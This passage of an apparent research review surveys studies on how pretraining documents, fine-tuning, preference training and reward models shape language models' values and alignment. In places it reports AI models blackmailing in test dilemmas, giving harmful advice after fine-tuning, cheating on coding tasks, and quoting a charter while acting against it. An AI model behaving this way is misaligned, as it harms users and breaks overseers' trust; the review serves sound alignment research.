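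Kutasov and colleagues' comparison also lacks a control that OpenAI had. Their baseline model was trained without the documents, so the result can't separate the effect of good examples from that of any text about AI and ethics. They acknowledge that they don't know what the stories need to contain.

Much of the work concerned ordinary demonstrations, and it shows how narrow the effect of those can be. The table gives the average misalignment rate on three dilemmas for versions of Claude Sonnet 4:

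| Additional training | Amount | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas does the right thing | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the score on the test but didn't reduce misaligned behavior in a broader automated audit. Training on advice did better on the audit, even though the user faced the dilemma in those examples, not the AI. Without a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit the constitution more closely, the rate of misaligned behavior rose from about 1% to 19%.

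Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that did train on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods. Despite this improvement, the matter isn't settled within Anthropic. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The remark is about alignment training in general, so it applies equally to demonstrations and stories.

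### When later training leaves a choice open

Kutasov and colleagues' explanation implies that pretraining text matters most where post-training gives no guidance. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this with an invented job, assigning crews to trading ships. A dispatcher can choose a crew because it is the cheapest or because it comes first under a charter, a set of rules about qualifications and fair turns. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents. One version was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit.

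Both versions then trained on 8,192 example assignments in which the cheapest crew was also the charter's choice, so the examples fit either motive. In tests where the motives conflicted, the documents largely determined what the models did, with the charter model following the charter 90% of the time and the profit model choosing the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The effect was easy to overturn. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which profit took priority over the charter, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

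That reversal is less surprising than the ratio of 190 million tokens to 164 examples suggests. The other 8,028 examples didn't show which motive to prefer, so the only examples that did favored profit. The 164 were also direct demonstrations of the task, which tend to strongly affect behavior that a model has had little practice in. But real post-training data are rarely free of examples that favor the wrong motive, and most developers couldn't find every one.

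Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach rules that post-training never demonstrates. The example assignments called for only five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air applied the other two clauses 53% of the time with the charter documents and 19% without them. A smaller model improved less, from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

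The effect also depended on the post-training method. The charter documents raised charter-following in a Gemma model by 34 percentage points when post-training used demonstrations, but by 8 points when it used reinforcement learning on the same ambiguous task without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still picked the cheapest crew. These results support the explanation that reinforcement learning is one reason OpenAI's results were weaker.

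OpenAI's experiment still doesn't fit well with the idea that pretraining fills the gaps left by post-training. Its post-training contained no safety examples, so the stories should have influenced behavior, but they had no clear effect on the agent tests. Training on thousands of coding problems may already teach a model how to act when a test is in its way, which would have left no gap for the stories to fill. Or the stories may have been too different from the tasks for the model to connect the two.

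Most of Baines and colleagues' results come from a single training run per condition and a fairly simple task. They expect that leading developers have better methods than the published ones. Their review of other work also finds mixed results. For example, they describe a study by Cho and colleagues in which documents about a constitution helped in several settings, but helped less when the model had to resist pressure.

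### Confining bad behavior to a marked context

Documents about AI can also describe *when* an AI misbehaves. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) uses such documents to revisit emergent misalignment, which aligned stories hadn't prevented. The team includes Tice and an OpenAI researcher who worked on the company's test.

The researchers invented a word for a special context and trained a base model on 300 million tokens of documents about it. In these documents, AI systems give harmful advice inside the context, for research purposes, and behave normally everywhere else. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky advice about health, money and extreme sports, with prompts that placed it in the special context. Finally, they tested the model without those prompts.

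In a 120-billion-parameter model, training on the documents lowered the rate of risky advice from 49% to 21%, and the average rate of misalignment on six broader tests from 41% to 17%. The comparison model had the same prompts but hadn't trained on the documents, so the difference came from the meaning that midtraining gave to the word. The model trained on the documents still learned harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German.

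The results didn't carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Prompts that merely resembled the special context also brought back some of the bad behavior. A simpler method did at least as well without midtraining. During fine-tuning, the prompt includes a plain instruction to give harmful advice, so that the model associates the bad advice with the instruction. Later prompts omit the instruction.

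### Values from the first token

Tice and colleagues found that late documents worked nearly as well as early ones, but Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues reported a larger difference in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026). They used a language model to write comments of about 53 tokens in which an assistant reacts to a document in the first person and refers to a written constitution. They inserted these comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents, half of them harmful and half benign by volume. A special marker before each comment showed that the assistant was speaking.

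The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model got the comments from the start and another got the same comments only in midtraining. Both then had the same 300,000 demonstrations. The researchers tested them on Chiu and colleagues' dilemmas, which neither the comments nor the demonstrations had targeted:

| Advantage of starting early, in percentage points | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
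|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
| Hard questions about the constitution | about 7 | 14 |

The models that got the comments early also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others favored learning and creativity. Midtraining alone was at least as good for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

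The distance between training documents and test questions may also explain why Minder and colleagues' results conflict with those of Tice and colleagues. Tice and colleagues' late documents described situations much like the test questions, which a model can learn quickly. Minder and colleagues' dilemmas required the model to apply general principles to unfamiliar cases, which may take exposure in many different contexts. The difference may be harder to detect in small models, since starting early gave only a slight advantage on the dilemmas in the smaller run.

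The early comments improved results on the dilemmas only when the post-training demonstrations were written in the same style. With ordinary demonstrations for the same prompts, most of the gain disappeared, apparently because the finished assistant no longer drew on the character from pretraining.

Some of what the models learned from the comments carried over to the assistant even when post-training didn't teach it. The researchers removed every demonstration that cited a particular article of the constitution and post-trained the models on the rest. The model with early comments still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without comments never cited it.

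Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can't install values that a model didn't learn in pretraining, but their evidence doesn't establish such a hard limit. Varying the share of safety examples in the demonstrations from 0% to 60% had little effect on the dilemma results, but they didn't try preference optimization or reinforcement learning. The value rankings of their early models also resembled those of much larger commercial models, which presumably acquired them in other ways. The experiment better supports the weaker claim that pretraining biases the values a model has after post-training. Two models with the same comments and the same post-training ended up with different priorities because the comments came at different points in training.

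## Value leanings inherited from the base model

Nearly every developer wants an assistant to be honest and never blackmail anyone, but people who agree on that can still disagree about how to weigh personal freedom against family ties, or how many immigrants a country should admit. An assistant can lean one way on such questions even if nobody decided that it should. Some of the best evidence that these leanings come from the base model involves the reward models that developers use in post-training.

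### What a reward model learns

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, and developers train it on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The standard method turns the scores of the two responses into a probability that the chosen one wins:

P(chosen wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)))

The probability of the recorded choice is 50% if the two responses score equally and 88% if the chosen one scores 2 points higher. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

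If the preference pairs used to train a network compare emails, recipes and computer programs, they contain almost no information about whether "love" should score higher than "freedom". The network still gives each word a score, which has to come largely from what it learned before it saw any preferences.

Christian and colleagues looked for value leanings inherited from the base model in ten leading public reward models, six of which started from Llama and four from Gemma. They used 54 prompts that asked for the best or worst thing in the world in one word. With one-word answers, researchers can score every token in the vocabulary and find the highest-scoring answer without sampling. But each token requires a separate pass through the network, so for the main comparison they scored only words from dictionaries compiled by psychologists.

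One dictionary lists words of agency, which concern a person's own goals ("success", "freedom"), and words of communion, which concern relationships ("love", "friends"). The Llama reward models ranked agency words higher as answers about the best thing than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread around them, was 0.40 to 0.43. For bell-shaped data, a d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group is larger than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

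The Llama models lean toward agency only in comparison with the Gemma models, since both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. On average, the top ten for the Gemma models included five communion words and no agency words, while the top ten for the Llama models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just a tendency to favor certain words. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Words about care also reversed. But words about authority ranked higher with the Llama models as both the best and the worst thing, and words about loyalty and sanctity did the same with the Gemma models. Those differences may reflect how familiar the words are more than they reflect values.

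### Tracing the leaning back

The language models that the reward models started from show the same split. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that a small Gemma model and a small Llama model gave to 82 nouns as answers. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions.

They also compared the models without a dictionary. The formula for the best result under a KL penalty works in reverse, so for any two models one can calculate the reward that would turn one into the other. Apart from a constant, it is proportional to the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. Very rare tokens distort this measure, so the researchers weighted it by the average probability:

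score = ½ · (p + q) · (ln q − ln p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the score is about 0.48. If p is one in a trillion and q is one in a billion for a meaningless token, the logarithms differ by much more, but the score is only about 0.000000003.

For the prompt about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". In a later comparison of instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size.

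### The same preferences, different starting models

Public reward models differ in their training as well as their starting points, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same settings and preference data for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models' word scores was widest at the start. It narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stayed about the same without closing. The Gemma reward model came to score words like "choice" higher, and the Llama one came to score words like "families" higher.

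The researchers also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection. The source of the data made little difference, but more data reduced the gap, and they estimate that mitigating it took about 100,000 pairs or more. That amount isn't unusual, since AMD used 150,000 pairs for Instella-MoE. So for this pair of models, the inherited leaning looks more like a need for extra training data than a hard limit.

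But the result didn't extend to a third reward model, which started from Qwen2.5 3B and leaned even further toward communion than the Gemma one. Its gap with Llama didn't narrow during training on the 77,000 pairs and remained after training on 106,000. There was also a large gap between public Gemma and Llama reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those models used a method that deliberately preserves some of the language model's abilities, and it may have preserved the model's leanings too.

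All of these controlled runs started from instruction-tuned models, which had already been through their developers' post-training. The runs therefore show that a reward model inherits leanings from its starting model, but not that those leanings came from pretraining. The evidence for a link to pretraining comes from the word probabilities in the pretrained versions.

### Two routes into the assistant

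A base model's leaning can reach the finished assistant in two ways. The assistant starts from the base model, and the KL penalty keeps it close to that model. If the reward model has the same leaning, it also rewards the assistant for moving further in that direction.

Suppose a base model favors freedom in 60% of its answers to some question and love in the other 40%. If the reward model scores both equally, the optimal share for freedom under a penalty for departing from the base model is still 60%. If the reward model scores answers favoring freedom 0.2 points higher, that share rises to 80% at a penalty strength of β = 0.2 and to 92% at β = 0.1. Weakening the penalty to escape the base model's leaning therefore gives the reward model's leaning more influence.

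*One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a reward model may also favor the writing style of its own base model. An assistant from the same family could then earn high scores for familiar phrasing, whatever the quality of its answers. Using a reward model from a different family would avoid that match but bring in the other family's leanings.

Christian and colleagues didn't train assistants with their reward models, so we don't know how much of the leaning reaches users. In the example, the reward applies directly to a choice between freedom and love, but most conversations don't involve such a choice.

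### Stances that change within a few hundred steps

Bhatia and colleagues studied the assistants themselves and found that their expressed values changed easily. A small Llama 3 model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 early in fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

The direction of the shift depended on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. Among the examples that resembled the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were supportive. The creators of these datasets mainly wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to take positions on immigration.

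Preference optimization came next and usually had a smaller effect. The table shows how much the average probability of a supportive answer changed after training on UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. PPO uses a reward model and a KL penalty, and SimPO is similar to direct preference optimization (DPO) but needs no reference model.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
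| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That seems fair for abortion, but the largest change on climate is bigger than the rise in support for immigration that fine-tuning on Alpaca produced.

The researchers suspected that the preference data caused the small effects. In the standard datasets, the chosen and rejected responses mostly differed in length, tone or style but took much the same position. So they had a language model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and always labeled the same side as preferred.

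When training favored supportive answers on immigration, DPO raised the share of supportive answers by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. When training favored opposing answers, DPO moved the model only partway toward opposition, because the fine-tuned model rarely gave opposing answers. PPO hardly changed the model's stance in either direction, though it had more effect when the researchers weakened the KL penalty. Preference training can therefore change a model's stances, but only if the preferred and rejected answers express different values and the method lets the model move away from its starting point.

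Research on other models also points to supervised fine-tuning as an important influence on a model's behavior. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them only supervised fine-tuning. On ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and programming tasks that tempt a model to cheat, these versions behaved much like the released ones, which had also been through other training such as reinforcement learning. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families. The comparison also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning, because all the models compared had been through both.

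Preference training had a more visible effect on Olmo 3 7B. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels report that supervised fine-tuning strengthened safety-related values and DPO then weakened them. They predicted DPO's effects from the preference pairs without running the training, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' explanation that the effect of preference training depends on how the chosen and rejected answers differ.

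### Whether the two findings conflict

In both Christian and colleagues' study and Bhatia and colleagues' study, ordinary preference data often left a good part of the starting leaning in place. The two sets of results therefore disagree much less than they seem to, although the first seems to put the source of a model's values in pretraining and the second in fine-tuning. Bhatia and colleagues' finding about preference data also suggests why the gap in Christian and colleagues' results was slow to close. If the two responses in a pair differ mainly in style, they do little to correct a reward model's ranking of love and freedom.

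The studies also measured different things. WildChat contains many examples of how to answer questions about contested policies, and a model can quickly copy that style. Those examples have little to do with whether "freedom" is a better one-word answer than "love". A model could learn to give both sides of the immigration debate without changing how it ranks the two words.

Some of the change in stance may also reflect a learned habit of not taking sides, since the conversations in WildChat come from an OpenAI model that tended to avoid doing so. This habit raises a model's neutral score, but the score doesn't show which side the model would take if a user insisted on an answer. The word test forces a choice, so it is better at detecting a weak leaning but worse at predicting ordinary conversation.

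Neither team applied the other's test to its own models. A direct check would be to fine-tune Gemma and Llama on the same conversations and compare their word rankings before and after. Without this comparison, we can't tell whether the leaning toward freedom or love would persist after the kind of fine-tuning that changed the stances on immigration.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a similar check on cognitive biases, such as choosing a larger number after a question that mentions one. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, repeating each combination three times with different random seeds. They measured 32 biases in each of the 12 models and tested whether the models grouped better by base model or by dataset. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean tighter groups, grouping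 by base model scored 0.10, grouping by dataset 0.03 and random grouping 0.01.

The base model therefore had more influence than the instruction data, and the researchers found the same pattern with Llama 2 and Mistral models. But 0.10 still indicates a loose grouping, and a tendency to make irrational choices isn't a value in the everyday sense.

### What differs between two model families

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only that the base model matters, not that its pretraining data is the cause. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining data. Llama and Gemma also differ in size, vocabulary and training recipe, and any of these might affect which words a model favors.

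Pretraining data can also contain the output of models that have already been post-trained. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) notes that Qwen2.5's developers used earlier instruction-tuned Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. The Qwen reward model's communion leaning might therefore come partly from an older assistant rather than from text people wrote on the web.

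Leanings can pass from one model to another through training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on the output of larger ones that favored one group's opinions. The small models picked up this preference even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions.

A more direct approach is to examine the pretraining text. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open model families and used language models to classify the documents. In Olmo 3's main pretraining data, 3.8% of the sampled documents leaned left and 2.2% leaned right. Its fine-tuning data contained less political text, but left-leaning examples outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one. The classifier missed left-leaning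 news articles more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

Across eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, the stances in the data correlated at 0.88 with the stances of the models. The correlation was already present in most of the base models. This is consistent with models absorbing the politics of their pretraining text, but doesn't prove that they do. The stances in the different pretraining collections were very similar, so the study couldn't test whether different data would give a model different politics. A factor that makes a position common in writing, such as its popularity with the public, might also affect the models through the fine-tuning data.

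### Changing only the pretraining

To isolate pretraining as a cause, researchers have to change the data and keep everything else the same. Minder and colleagues came close to this by adding comments about a written constitution to the training data. The comments changed the finished models' value rankings only when they appeared from the start of pretraining. Models that saw the comments early and models that saw them late learned to predict exactly the same set of tokens, so the difference came from the timing. Removing harmful documents from pretraining without adding comments left the model with the same priorities as the ordinary one.

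The early models' advantage also survived some attempts to disrupt it. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, all the models did worse on moral dilemmas and questions about the constitution, but the early ones were still ahead. When the researchers removed the internal direction that makes a model refuse requests, every model became much easier to misuse, but the early models kept their lead on the tests of values.

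This is the strongest evidence here that pretraining data can affect a model's value priorities after post-training, but the change appeared only in the larger of two training runs, with 3 billion parameters. The comments were also designed to teach values to an assistant, so their effect doesn't show that ordinary web text caused the difference between Llama and Gemma.

How long an existing leaning lasts also depends on the method that follows. Liu and colleagues tested this with survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They first fine-tuned 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B on different mixtures of the two, which produced models that ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. They then tried to bring each one back to an even balance:

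| Second stage of training | What it took to restore balance |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | A mixture between 40% and 60%, whatever the starting point |
| DPO | A clear majority of opposing answers, if the starting leaning was extreme |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | For some starting points, no mixture was enough |

These leanings came from fine-tuning, but the same could apply to leanings inherited from pretraining. GRPO provides little training signal when a model nearly always gives the same answer, so it can barely change that model's leanings. A round of supervised fine-tuning removes this limit.

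Two models with the same final leaning can also differ in how easily it can be overridden. Liu and colleagues tried to override the preferences of models that had ended up Republican. Among those trained in two stages, they flipped 10% of answers in models that had been neutral after the first stage, but only 2% in models that had already been Republican. The second group had more training in the same direction, which may explain the whole difference.

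Later training can weaken a value even when the training is unrelated to it. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) took a Llama model that had learned compassion for animals from synthetic documents in midtraining, then trained one copy to be generally helpful and another to write code. On English questions about the treatment of animals, the coding version scored 32 percentage points higher than the helpful one. The difference was 26 points in other languages, although all the post-training data were in English.
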